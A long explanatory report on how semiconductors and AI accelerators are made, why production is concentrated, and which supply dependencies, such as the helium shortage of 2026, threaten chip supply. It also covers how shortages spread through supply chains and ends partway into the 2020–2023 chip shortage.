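# Securing the Supply of Semiconductors and AI Compute: Government Policy and Open Markets

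## How chips are made, and why production is concentrated

A semiconductor chip is a thin piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits. The largest hold between 50 and 200 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Chips run cars, telephones, medical devices and weapons, and are now the main physical input to artificial intelligence. Compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems, consists of chips, memory and the data centres that house them.

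A few companies, many of them in East Asia, make most of the chips whose supply governments want to secure. After a worldwide shortage began in late 2020, governments in America, Europe and Asia turned to subsidies, tariffs, export rules and alliances to protect that supply. Whether these measures work, and whether they justify giving up some of the benefits of open trade, depends a good deal on how the industry turns a design into a working machine. This section follows an AI accelerator, a processor built for the calculations used to train and run AI models, because it passes through nearly every stage of the industry.

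### From design to server

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the accelerators that provide the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments. The four American companies own no fabs, which are factories that make chips on silicon wafers. They send their designs to foundries, which make chips for other companies.

Engineers first describe a chip's circuit in code. Programs then convert the code into standard blocks of transistors, place the blocks and route billions of wires between them. The American firms Synopsys and Cadence and a unit of Germany's Siemens hold over 85% of the market for these programs, as Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026) report in *EDA Market Primer*. A modern design takes 12 to 24 months, and about 65% of that time goes on verification, which means proving that the circuit works before it is made.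 A set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer, costs around $40 million for an advanced chip. An error that forces a second attempt costs $50–100 million and delays the product by 6 to 12 months.

Customers also commit to a foundry when they design a chip. Manufacturing processes have labels such as "3 nm" (nanometres), which now refer to a generation of technology more than to any length on the chip. At 3 nm, foundries impose more than 25,000 design rules and specify which software customers must use to check their designs. One foundry therefore cannot simply manufacture a design finished for another.

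A lithography machine prints a chip's pattern by projecting light through a mask, or reflecting it off one, and shrinking the pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Other machines etch the pattern, add new material and prepare the surface for the next layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Older deep-ultraviolet machines still print most layers, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. ASML buys from 5,100 suppliers but develops its optics with a single partner, Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany. heise online's *Lithography systems* (April 2026) attributes the slow growth of ASML's output partly to its dependence on Zeiss and on Trumpf, a German laser maker. In the $136.2 billion market for all chipmaking equipment in 2025, TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks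 ASML first with $27.5 billion. The rest of the top five are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

Taiwan's TSMC runs these machines for nearly every accelerator designer. It took 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9%, China's SMIC 5.4%, Taiwan's UMC 3.9% and the American firm GlobalFoundries 3.2%. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects TSMC to have 44% in 2026 of a wider market that includes companies making their own non-memory chips. The narrower figure is more useful to an accelerator designer, who can't buy capacity that a rival keeps for itself. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm devices to market in the first quarter of 2026,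 ahead of TSMC. But those devices, Panther Lake and the Exynos 2600, are the two companies' own products, so they show that the processes work but not that either company could take over Nvidia's orders.

An accelerator is of little use without memory that can supply it with data quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor, and three companies make almost all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix held 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Shares within this group can change quickly, as Samsung had only 15% a year earlier. HBM is a premium form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) notes that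 the two are made on the same production lines. Making more of one therefore means making less of the other until someone builds another line. In ordinary DRAM, the three companies also compete with CXMT, a Chinese company whose share rose from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026.

Packaging then joins the processor and memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a base with very dense wiring. Testing comes before and after this step because one faulty piece can waste an expensive package. By Zeng's account, TSMC has raised its target for CoWoS to 125,000 wafers a month, compared with 165,000 for its 3 nm process, so packaging is no longer a small finishing step. Orders that TSMC could not fit in have gone to specialist packaging and testing firms, led by ASE and SPIL of Taiwan. SemiMedia reported a forecast that the industry's advanced packaging capacity would double in 2026,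 but *Fab Tracker April 2026* (2026), a survey of factory projects, reported that capacity was still short in April. Conventional packaging requires less skill and capital, and the consulting firm BCG already named China as a leader in it in 2021.

Contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's Foxconn and Quanta mount the finished modules in servers. Most servers go to a few buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Delivered accelerators add no usable compute while their owners wait for a building or a grid connection, and a data centre draws roughly twice the power rating of the chips inside it.

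### Chips that cannot replace one another

The accelerator is a leading-edge logic chip, meaning that it performs calculations and is made with the most advanced process in volume production. Its server also contains memory and many mature chips, which are made with older processes and do jobs such as regulating voltage. Most of the chips in cars and industrial machines are also mature. ASML introduced the PAS 5500, one of the machines used to make mature chips, in the early 1990s, and says such systems still produce around two-thirds of the components in devices such as the latest smartphones.

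The OECD's *The chip landscape* (2025) maps where each type of chip comes from. It measures capacity by the number of wafers a fab can start each month, converted to a standard 8-inch size.

| Type of chip | Largest producers (million wafers a month) | Largest planned additions | Fabs that make only this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic (below 20 nm) | Taiwan 1.55, United States 0.84, China 0.39 | United States 0.62, Taiwan 0.47 | 96% of 48 |
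| Commodity memory (DRAM and flash storage) | South Korea 4.58, China 2.37, Japan 2.21 | South Korea 2.36, United States 1.71 | over 88% of 79 |
| Mature logic (20 nm and above) | China 4.23, Taiwan 2.48, Japan 1.24 | China 0.81, Japan 0.18 | about 25% of 244 |
| Analog | China 3.64, Taiwan 2.09, United States 1.90 | United States 0.64, China 0.57 | 27% of 345 |
| Power | China 6.28, Taiwan 2.42, Japan 1.60 | China 0.48, Germany 0.32 | just over half of 475 |

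The numbers are rough. A fab that can make both analog and power chips is counted in full under both, which inflates the lower rows. The "advanced logic" category includes much more than the leading edge. Wafer counts also don't reflect how many working chips each wafer yields.

The last column shows why a glut in one row does not relieve a shortage in another. Fabs for advanced logic and for commodity memory are almost all single-purpose. The OECD observes that a fab set up for analog or power chips cannot make logic or memory. Even two processes with the same nanometre label are not interchangeable. Almost 80% of South Korea's capacity lies between 6 nm and 22 nm, but most of that capacity makes memory and cannot be used for advanced processors. Fabs for mature chips are more flexible, since many offer several processes and can shift their mix as orders change, but they cannot make accelerators.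 A shortage of mature chips can still hold up AI servers, because a server needs its cheap power chips as well as its HBM.

### Why so few firms and places

Cost is the most obvious reason production is concentrated. In 2021 BCG estimated that the industry spent 22% of chip sales on research and 26% on capital investment, and found no other industry that spent as large a share of sales on both. A leading-edge fab costs well over $10 billion, and TSMC alone planned to invest up to $54 billion in 2026, according to *Fab Tracker April 2026*. These costs favor large fabs, because owners must spread them over as many wafers as possible. In the OECD's data, the average advanced-logic fab starts 72,000 wafers a month and the average mature-logic fab 47,000. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are planning memory fabs that would start 330,000 to 450,000 a month.

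Experience matters about as much. The yield of a process is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a wafer with room for N chips costs C to process and the yield is y, each working chip costs C/(N × y). Raising the yield from 50% to 80% thus cuts the cost per working chip by more than a third, with the same machines and materials. Engineers raise yields by running wafers, finding the defects and adjusting the process, so the company with the most orders learns fastest. Lower costs and fewer failures then bring it more orders. A newcomer can buy ASML's machines if its government and ASML's allow it, but it will still lack TSMC's years of experience using them.

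The split between designers and foundries strengthens the effect. A company that makes only its own chips has to fill its fabs with its own products, while a foundry pools the orders of Nvidia, Apple, AMD and many others, and can fill larger fabs more steadily than any one of them could. Designers avoid the capital cost of fabs, which helps explain how companies like Google and Amazon could enter chip design. But it also means that rival designers have their chips made by the same company. The OECD finds that China and Taiwan are the only large producers where foundries account for more than half of domestic capacity, while more than half of American capacity belongs to companies that make chips only for themselves.

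Partnerships with specialised suppliers also reinforce concentration. Kundojjala and colleagues describe how foundries develop the technical files for a new process jointly with design-software firms, starting about 24 months before production. ASML works with Zeiss in a similar way. These partnerships benefit the firms already in them, and a new competitor would have to displace several at once. Earlier government support, as well as the market, contributed to this concentration. BCG credits East Asia's strength in manufacturing to public incentives, infrastructure and skilled workers.

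Where chips are made has shifted somewhat. In 2021 BCG reported that all capacity below 10 nm was in Taiwan (92%) and South Korea (8%). Since then TSMC has opened its first fab in Arizona, and Intel has begun making chips there with its newest process. However, most planned capacity is going to the economies and companies that already dominate, and the United States is gaining the most in advanced logic.

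### Why supply responds slowly

Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity has been doubling about every nine months. A new fab takes several times as long to start production. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, and *Fab Tracker April 2026* dates its 4 nm production to 2025. The company's first Japanese fab, which uses older processes, took about three years. Three to five years is therefore a reasonable range for a new site. Expanding an existing site is quicker, but CXMT planned to install machines at its Shanghai site in the second half of 2026 and did not expect to raise output there until 2027.

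If the amount of compute added each year grows 2.5-fold annually, it will be about 39 times larger after four years. Better chips will provide part of that increase, so demand for wafers will rise by much less, but a company deciding today whether to build a fab still has to guess how large the market will be. If it guesses too high, it will have an idle factory. Kumar (2026), a chip researcher and company founder, argues in *The Endless Chip War* that manufacturers tend to expand cautiously because demand for chips has always moved in cycles.

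In an existing fab, a wafer takes about three months to process, and longer on the newest processes, because its layers are added one at a time. Processing takes so long that a new ASML inspection machine can reveal defects up to a month and a half earlier than electrical tests at the end of the line. Packaging and testing add further weeks, so accelerators ordered today would be finished several months from now, even with a free production slot. A slot may not be available, since TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines were full in mid-2026 and capacity was rationed through higher prices and longer queues.

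Buyers who look for another source must then wait for qualification, the testing that confirms a supplier's part works reliably in a given product. The makers of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, were all experienced and still faced delays. Nvidia raised its speed requirements, which forced them to revise their designs and set back output, according to TrendForce's *2026 HBM Outlook* (2026). Samsung finished validation first and began shipping in the second quarter of 2026. SK Hynix, the market leader, had problems with signal timing and postponed mass production to the third quarter, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in June. A newcomer should expect longer delays, since even an incumbent can lose a quarter or more.

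Changing foundries is slower still. The physical layout alone takes 4 to 7 months, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, and the new version then needs verification, masks and trial wafers, so a year is an optimistic estimate for the whole process. Mature chips are also hard to replace. A carmaker or aircraft manufacturer that swaps an old chip for a newer one may have to re-engineer hardware and software and obtain new safety certification. For some military and aerospace uses, Kumar doubts that a replacement exists, because older chips withstand harsh conditions better.

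### Three aims of chip policy

Officials tend to use the word "security" for aims that call for different policies. One aim is to protect a country's own supply of chips, so that its hospitals, carmakers, armed forces and data centres still get them if a source fails. Factories that use older processes, have foreign owners or are in dependable partner countries can often meet this need. BCG, for instance, proposed that the United States keep enough leading-edge capacity at home for defence, aerospace and critical infrastructure, and rely on trade for the rest.

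Staying ahead in technology means having the best designs, processes and machines before others do. Kumar traces this contest back to the missiles and space missions of the 1960s. A country can lead in this sense and still depend on others for production. American firms design most of the world's accelerators and sell most of the software for designing them, yet they rely on a Taiwanese company to make the chips.

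Denying chips to a rival restricts the rival's supply but adds no wafers at home. Kumar holds that American denial crippled the Soviet Union's ability to build modern precision weapons and made it lose the Cold War. The second claim attributes a lot to one cause among many, but the episode does show that denial is an old aim with its own rationale. Denial can also weaken a country's technological leadership, because its companies lose customers and have less money for research, and because the rival's own suppliers may take the business. TechInsights found that Chinese equipment makers gained ground as foreign ones pulled back under American-led export restrictions.

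A policy can serve one of these aims and do little for the others. TSMC's fabs in Arizona, for example, add to America's supply of leading-edge chips, but they do not put an American manufacturer ahead or hold back a Chinese one.

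## Which dependencies are dangerous

Chipmakers and their toolmakers buy from thousands of firms, and no government could guard against the failure of every one. A government that wants to protect its country's chip supply therefore has to decide which suppliers' loss would do the most harm. A buyer is dependent on an outside supplier if it relies on that supplier for an input, and its vulnerability is the harm that would remain after it had used its stocks, substitutes and other sources. A fab that buys all its protective gloves from one foreign firm is completely dependent on that firm but barely vulnerable to losing it, because it could change brands within days.

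A concentrated market, in which supply comes from a few sources, becomes a chokepoint only if buyers also cannot replace those sources quickly. Wilse-Samson, in *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure*, lists four features that create a chokepoint: concentration, difficulty of substitution, criticality (how much stops without the input) and the time needed to build alternatives. Wilse-Samson argues that a dependence lacking even one of these gives a foreign government little leverage. The argument is about coercion, but the same features matter when a war or a fire stops a supplier from delivering.

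The price of an input is a poor guide to its importance. *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), a report by Chris Miller and Carl Jackson for the American Enterprise Institute, estimates that a $5 billion industry of specialty gases and chemicals underpins a chip industry worth $1 trillion. A chip factory that runs out of one gas usually can't make up for it with more of another, so losing even a cheap input can stop production. But buyers can also more easily afford to hold a reserve of a cheap input, or to pay double for it in an emergency.

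### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each supplier's percentage market share and add up the squares. A market with a single supplier scores 100², or 10,000, while one with ten equal suppliers scores 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring makes large suppliers count for much more than small ones.

Fabs use helium to carry heat away from wafers, and producers mostly extract it from natural gas. The table applies the index to the US Geological Survey's estimates of 2024 helium output by country (USGS, 2025), first with Qatar and then without it.

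| Country | Output (million cubic metres) | Share | Share squared | Share without Qatar | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 81 | 43.8% | 1,917 | 66.9% | 4,481 |
| Qatar | 64 | 34.6% | 1,197 | – | – |
| Russia | 17 | 9.2% | 84 | 14.0% | 197 |
| Algeria | 11 | 5.9% | 35 | 9.1% | 83 |
| Canada | 6 | 3.2% | 11 | 5.0% | 25 |
| China | 3 | 1.6% | 3 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Poland | 3 | 1.6% | 3 | 2.5% | 6 |
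| Index | | | about 3,250 | | about 4,800 |

The same method gives an index of about 3,900 for the three HBM makers and the maximum of 10,000 for EUV lithography machines, which only ASML makes.

One buyer's purchases can be far more concentrated than the world market. Taiwan's chipmakers got nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026), an analysis for the trade publication DIGITIMES. Qatar's share alone puts their concentration index above 7,700, more than twice the figure for world output. The 88% covers rare gases as a group, so it only approximates Taiwan's reliance on Qatari helium.

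Two markets with the same index can be very different for buyers. Buyers in one might hold six months of stock and have a second material that works nearly as well, while buyers in the other might have neither. The index also leaves out the time needed to switch. An accelerator designer that loses one HBM supplier must still wait for the others to find capacity and pass the designer's tests.

The index also omits risks that suppliers share. Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, buys helium from three suppliers, one of which restricted its deliveries in 2026, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Buying from three suppliers is good protection if they draw on different gas fields, but no better than buying from one if they all fill their tanks at the same plant. National totals can also hide this problem. All of Qatar's helium, for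 example, comes from a single industrial complex.

A shared risk can also connect otherwise unrelated inputs. The war with Iran in 2026 threatened supplies of both helium from Qatar and bromine from Israel. South Korea gets 90% of its bromine, which chipmakers use in forming circuits, from Israel, according to a Nikkei report cited in EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. The South Korean government responded to the war by checking supplies of 14 chip materials and types of equipment for which the country relied heavily on the Middle East.

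### Time to survive and time to recover

David Simchi-Levi, a supply-chain researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his co-authors compare two lengths of time. Time to survive is how long a buyer can keep producing after an input stops arriving. Time to recover is how long it takes to restore the lost supply or replace it. If the buyer can survive for longer than the recovery takes, it loses no output, however large the supplier's share was. For an input that the buyer holds in stock,

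time to survive = stock ÷ (daily use − daily deliveries that continue).

A hypothetical fab uses 100 units of gas a day, 88 from one source and 12 from others, and holds 4,000 units in stock. If the main source fails, the fab has to draw 88 units a day from its stock, which lasts about 45 days. Replacing the source takes 90 days, so the fab has only 12 units a day for the second half of that period. If it cuts its use to 70 units a day from the start, it draws 58 a day from stock and runs out after about 69 days, three weeks before the new supply arrives.

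How much the cut in gas use helps depends on how the fab achieves it. Over 90 days the fab would normally use 9,000 units, but it has only 5,080, counting its stock and continuing deliveries. Suppose its output is proportional to the gas it uses. If it saves gas by processing fewer wafers, it loses about 39 days' production, the same as if it had run at full speed until the stock ran out. If it recycles gas and can make its usual number of wafers with 70 units a day, it needs 6,300 units and loses about 17 days' production. With recycling, it would lose nothing if the other suppliers could raise their deliveries from 12 units a day to about 26.

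This method is useful because it does not require estimating how likely a war or an earthquake is. Its weakness is that the time to recover is often a guess. A buyer may have an agreement with a second supplier but find, in a real shortage, that all the failed supplier's other customers are turning to that supplier too.

### Lithography machines

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. Phenomenal World (2023) attributes this monopoly largely to persistence. The US government withdrew its funding for the technology and Intel found it could not finance the long development alone, which left ASML as the only company willing to keep investing.

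A halt to ASML's deliveries would not immediately stop chip production, because a fab buys a lithography machine once and runs it for years, whereas it consumes gas continuously. Existing machines would keep printing chips for as long as their owners could maintain them without ASML's engineers and spare parts. The halt would first affect new fabs and expansions of old ones, which would matter a good deal to AI developers because TSMC's most advanced lines were already full. Chipmakers could print some fine layers by passing wafers through older machines several times, but this costs more and produces more defects.

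Recovery would be very slow. China's effort to build its own chipmaking equipment shows how much harder lithography is than most other steps. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that Chinese toolmakers gained market share in 2025 in machines that deposit, etch and clean materials and in ion implanters, which alter the silicon's electrical properties. But lithography remained one of their weakest segments.

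ASML's own suppliers might be even harder to replace. Zeiss is its only partner for optics, so a long stoppage there would eventually halt production of new EUV machines, just as one at ASML would. Lin argues in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that the United States and its partners control many less familiar inputs to advanced chips, and adds that the importance of these inputs can be hard to judge even for someone who knows where to look.

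### The helium shock of 2026

Helium is almost the opposite case. Fabs need it every day, and other gases can't easily replace it. Moses Chan, a physicist at Penn State, told Marketplace that neon could do the cooling but might cost 10,000 times as much. Stocks help for a while, but liquid helium slowly boils away in storage. However, helium is the same element wherever it comes from, so a fab that loses its supplier can use another supplier's gas once it has checked the purity and arranged the shipping.

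When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones and missiles struck Ras Laffan, the complex that produces Qatar's helium, on 28 February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Qatar's state energy company halted production there on 2 March and within two days declared force majeure, which excuses a supplier from its contracts when events beyond its control prevent delivery. The halt stopped liquefied natural gas as well as helium, since the complex produces both. Meanwhile, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, blocked shipments.

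*Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026) reports that Qatar produced 63 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, a third of the world's output, so each month without Qatar's supply removed about 5.2 million cubic metres from the market. Estimates of how long the loss would last changed within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that, after more strikes in mid-March, the company said repairs would take years and the damage would cut its annual helium exports by 14%. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, thought even a partial restart in six weeks was highly unlikely.

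Those two statements concern different losses. A 14% cut in Qatar's exports would remove about 5% of the world's supply, which other producers might replace over time, while a complete stoppage removes about a third. TrendForce (2026) reported signs of easing on 8 April, after Iran and the United States agreed to a ceasefire that depended on safe passage through the strait. By then spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, had risen by 40–100%. The easing did not last, and Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). In November, Marketplace still reported that about 30% of the world's supply was cut off.

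China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) interpreted the decision as an attempt to protect domestic supplies and a sign that Beijing did not expect the shortage to end soon. That is more plausible than an attempt to pressure foreign chipmakers, because China produced only 3 million cubic metres in 2024, less than 2% of world output, and *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist* (Li, 2026) noted in August that the country still imported heavily. The direct loss to other countries was probably small. The danger was that larger producers might ban exports too, since importers could replace Qatari helium only if other countries kept exporting.

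By mid-July, the United States had become the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). The switch took less than five months. In the spring, Tom's Hardware had described Ras Laffan as one of only two plants in the world that could make helium pure enough for chips. Either the other plant had a lot of spare gas, or more producers could reach the required purity than Tom's Hardware suggested.

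### Did fabs lose output?

Helium shortages have probably not disrupted chip production on any large scale. Early headlines predicted disruption within two weeks, but *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reports that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad helium-related disruption by 31 July. In November Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company closing a plant. Her account is weaker evidence, because she might not hear of a brief slowdown at a fab in Hsinchu or Icheon. A general stoppage at TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix would have been hard to miss, but these reports don't rule out small losses and delays.

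Preparation was part of the reason. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused shortages of helium and neon in 2022, and Tom's Hardware reported that South Korea then looked for more suppliers and began to develop its own production. SK Hynix said in March 2026 that it had several sources and enough stock, and TSMC expected no notable effect. Companies have an interest in reassuring customers and investors, so these statements would be weak evidence if the following months had not supported them. Samsung and SK Hynix also signed long-term supply agreements during the crisis, which suggests that they did not think their existing arrangements were enough.

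The size of the world market mattered more than Taiwan's share of purchases from Qatar. Taiwan's chipmakers lost the source of nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports, but the world lost only about 30% of its helium. As long as the remaining producers sold to the highest bidder, chipmakers could buy gas that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

Chipmakers could easily afford to pay more for helium. USGS's *Helium and Rare Gases* (2026) puts the base price of high-purity helium at about $12 per cubic metre in 2025. At that price, the world's entire 2024 output would have cost about $2.2 billion, less than a twentieth of what TSMC alone planned to invest in 2026. Doubling the price would barely change the cost of an accelerator, but it would matter to a university laboratory or a seller of party balloons. Chipmakers very likely outbid such users, although the reports do not show which of them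 went without.

Technical savings seem to have been less important. USGS found that US users seldom recycled helium in large-volume applications, although systems that capture and reuse the gas were becoming more common. A fab without such a system would have needed time to install one, but it could still have cut leaks and waste, as the invented fab did when it reduced its daily use.

The episode also shows how poorly import shares predict who will suffer. Hsiao judged Taiwan more exposed to Qatar than any other major buyer, but in March TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026) cited reports that the shortage was hitting South Korea harder. Four months later neither country had suffered broad disruption. Ranking them in advance would have required knowing how many days of gas each fab held and what its other suppliers had promised to deliver, which companies rarely publish.

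The remedy concentrated supply in the United States, which accounts for about two-thirds of the helium output in the table above once Qatar is excluded. The European Union has even fewer alternatives because it has banned imports of Russian helium since September 2024. American helium has the advantage of not passing through the Strait of Hormuz, but the US government sold its federal helium reserve in 2024 and added helium to its list of critical materials in October 2026. If Washington restricted exports during a shortage, as Beijing did, Taiwanese fabs would struggle to find another producer large enough to replace the United States. Supply can also be interrupted when the producer is willing to sell, as happened with Qatar.

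New plants may increase the supply of helium. Blue Spruce Operating, for instance, plans to build one in Wyoming, which already produces 20% of the world's helium, according to Marketplace. But that plant would also increase the American share of the supply.

### Chinese inputs to American fabs

A supplier's nationality can mislead even a buyer that knows exactly whom it pays, because the supplier may make its goods in another country. In October 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, published a study of what the US chip industry buys. *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026) reported that the industry spends roughly $27 billion a year on equipment and materials, 95% of it with companies based in the United States, Europe or Japan. The association found that the 95% figure understates the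 chipmakers' reliance on overseas production.

Some of that production is in China. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to US chipmakers comes from China, a figure that appears to come from the same study. On purchases of $27 billion, 5% is about $1.35 billion a year. Some of these goods may come from Chinese factories owned by American or Japanese firms. A count by company headquarters would miss them, but a Chinese export ban or a blockade could still stop them.

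The 5% is a share of spending, so it doesn't measure how much harm a cut-off would do. If the money goes to standard parts that factories in Malaysia or Mexico also make, American fabs could replace them at some extra cost. If it also buys a chemical that only one Chinese plant can produce to the required purity, losing that chemical could stop a production line even if every other input were available. The figure may also understate the reliance on China, because a part made in Japan can contain Chinese raw materials, including rare earths, whose supply China dominates.

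Identifying the dangerous dependencies requires checking, for each item fabs buy, how many days of stock each fab holds and how long a replacement would take. Miller and Jackson consider complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for the United States and recommend, among other measures, second suppliers whose products chipmakers have already tested and approved. AEI's report is about Chinese leverage, but such a supplier would be just as useful after a fire or an earthquake, because the months of testing would be over before the shortage began.

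## How chip shortages start and spread

Chipmakers got through the helium shock of 2026 by buying gas that would otherwise have gone to other users. A carmaker that runs short of a chip can rarely do the same, because few other companies use that chip and those that do are probably short of it too. Its production stops, it cancels orders for other parts, and companies that fear a shortage order more chips than they need. In this way, a fire at one plant or a bad sales forecast can grow into a worldwide shortage.

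### How one missing part stops a factory

A modern car typically contains 1,400 chips or more, and the carmaker can't finish the car without all of them. If a factory has enough of every other part for 1,000 cars but only enough of one chip for 600, it can finish only 600 cars. During the shortage that began in 2020, Ford parked thousands of unfinished vehicles at a racetrack in Kentucky while it waited for chips.

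The factory with 600 chips also has no use for the other 400 sets of seats and tyres. It cuts its orders, and their makers lose sales although nothing is wrong with their own plants. Sometimes the unused parts pile up instead. DRAMeXchange's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026), a bulletin from TrendForce's memory price service, describes how a lack of processors slowed server assembly in the spring of 2026. American cloud companies accumulated memory they could not yet use, even though memory was scarce worldwide.

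### The bullwhip effect

Swings in orders tend to grow as they pass from the final customer back to the chipmaker, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. Suppose a carmaker, its parts supplier and a chipmaker each keep one month's expected sales in stock, and each expects next month's sales to equal this month's. Each car needs one chip. Car sales fall from 100 a month to 90 and stay there.

| Month | Car sales | Carmaker's orders | Parts supplier's orders | Chipmaker's output |
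|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 140 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| 4 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

In the first month the carmaker uses 90 chips and wants 10 fewer in stock, so it orders 80. The parts supplier's sales fall by 20, so it cuts its stock by the same amount and orders 60. At the chipmaker, the 10% fall in car sales has become an 80% cut in output. A month later the chipmaker needs to produce 140, although car sales have not recovered.

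Real companies base their forecasts on more than one month, which makes the swings smaller. But wafers take months to process, so a chipmaker cannot raise output from 20 to 140 as soon as orders return, and its customers have to wait.

Fear of a shortage adds to the swings. Suppose a chipmaker can produce 100 chips a month, its customers need 120, and it divides its output in proportion to their orders. Each customer receives 83% of what it orders. A customer that orders more gets more, so they all inflate their orders by half, to 180 in total. Each still receives the same number of chips, now 56% of its order, but the gap between orders and output has grown from 20 to 80. Some buyers also place the same order with several distributors and plan to cancel the extras after the first delivery. If a chipmaker built a fab to fill such orders, many of them would be gone by the time the fab opened.

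### What natural disasters show about spreading losses

Companies' accounts of a shortage are an unreliable measure of the damage it did, since a firm with weak sales has a reason to blame its suppliers. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, avoided this problem by studying 41 natural disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013, each of which lasted under 30 days and did more than $1 billion of damage. Listed American companies must name any customer that accounts for over 10% of their sales, and the researchers used these filings to link suppliers to customers. They then compared sales growth between companies that had a supplier in a county hit by a disaster and companies that did not. They excluded supplier-customer pairs with headquarters within 300 miles of each other, so that the same disaster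 would not hit both.

When a disaster struck a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, compared with average growth of 10%. This effect is large given that the suppliers in the sample accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs. The fall was greatest three to four quarters after the disaster, possibly because customers drew on their inventories at first. Their sales did not later rise above normal to make up for the loss. Customers lost $2.40 in sales for every dollar of sales that suppliers lost.

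Customers suffered only when the supplier hit by a disaster made something hard to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat judged this by whether the supplier's industry sold differentiated goods, how much the supplier spent on research and its patents. Suppliers that scored high on these measures did not lose more sales in a disaster than other suppliers did, so the difference in harm to customers came from how easily they could buy elsewhere. The customers' other suppliers also lost sales, like the makers of seats and tyres in the example. A disaster at one company had no effect on another that had traded with it in the past but no longer did, so a general slump is unlikely to explain the results.

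The study covers all kinds of products. Most chips would score high on all three measures, but helium would not. The $2.40 is an average, and the figure for a chip that can stop a car factory could be much higher.

In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the damage from Japan's March 2011 earthquake and tsunami further through the economy. They used a credit agency's records of who bought from whom among roughly half of all Japanese firms, and identified which firms were in the disaster area. They then compared firms with close trading links to that area with firms whose links were more distant.

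| Firm's link to the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Bought from a stricken firm | 3.8 |
| Sold to a stricken firm | 3.1 |
| Bought from a customer of a stricken firm | 2.8 |
| Sold to a supplier of a stricken firm | 2.1 |

The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, so the 2.2-point fall in their growth would by itself have reduced national growth by about 0.1 point. Using a model of the whole economy, Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the total loss was 0.47 points, and that it would have been 0.21 points if firms inside the area had not traded with firms outside it. Trade with the area therefore accounted for more than half of the loss. The national figures are less certain than the comparisons between firms, because they depend on the model and because Japan also lost much of its electricity supply after the nuclear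 accident at Fukushima. Other economists have blamed the lost electricity for the long slump in industrial production.

### The shortage of 2020–2023

The chip shortage began in 2020 with a forecasting error. Early in the pandemic, carmakers expected their sales to collapse and cancelled chip orders. Meanwhile, people working and studying at home were buying computers and game consoles, and by the last quarter of 2020 sales of traditional computers were 26% higher than a year earlier. Chipmakers gave electronics companies the capacity that carmakers had given up.

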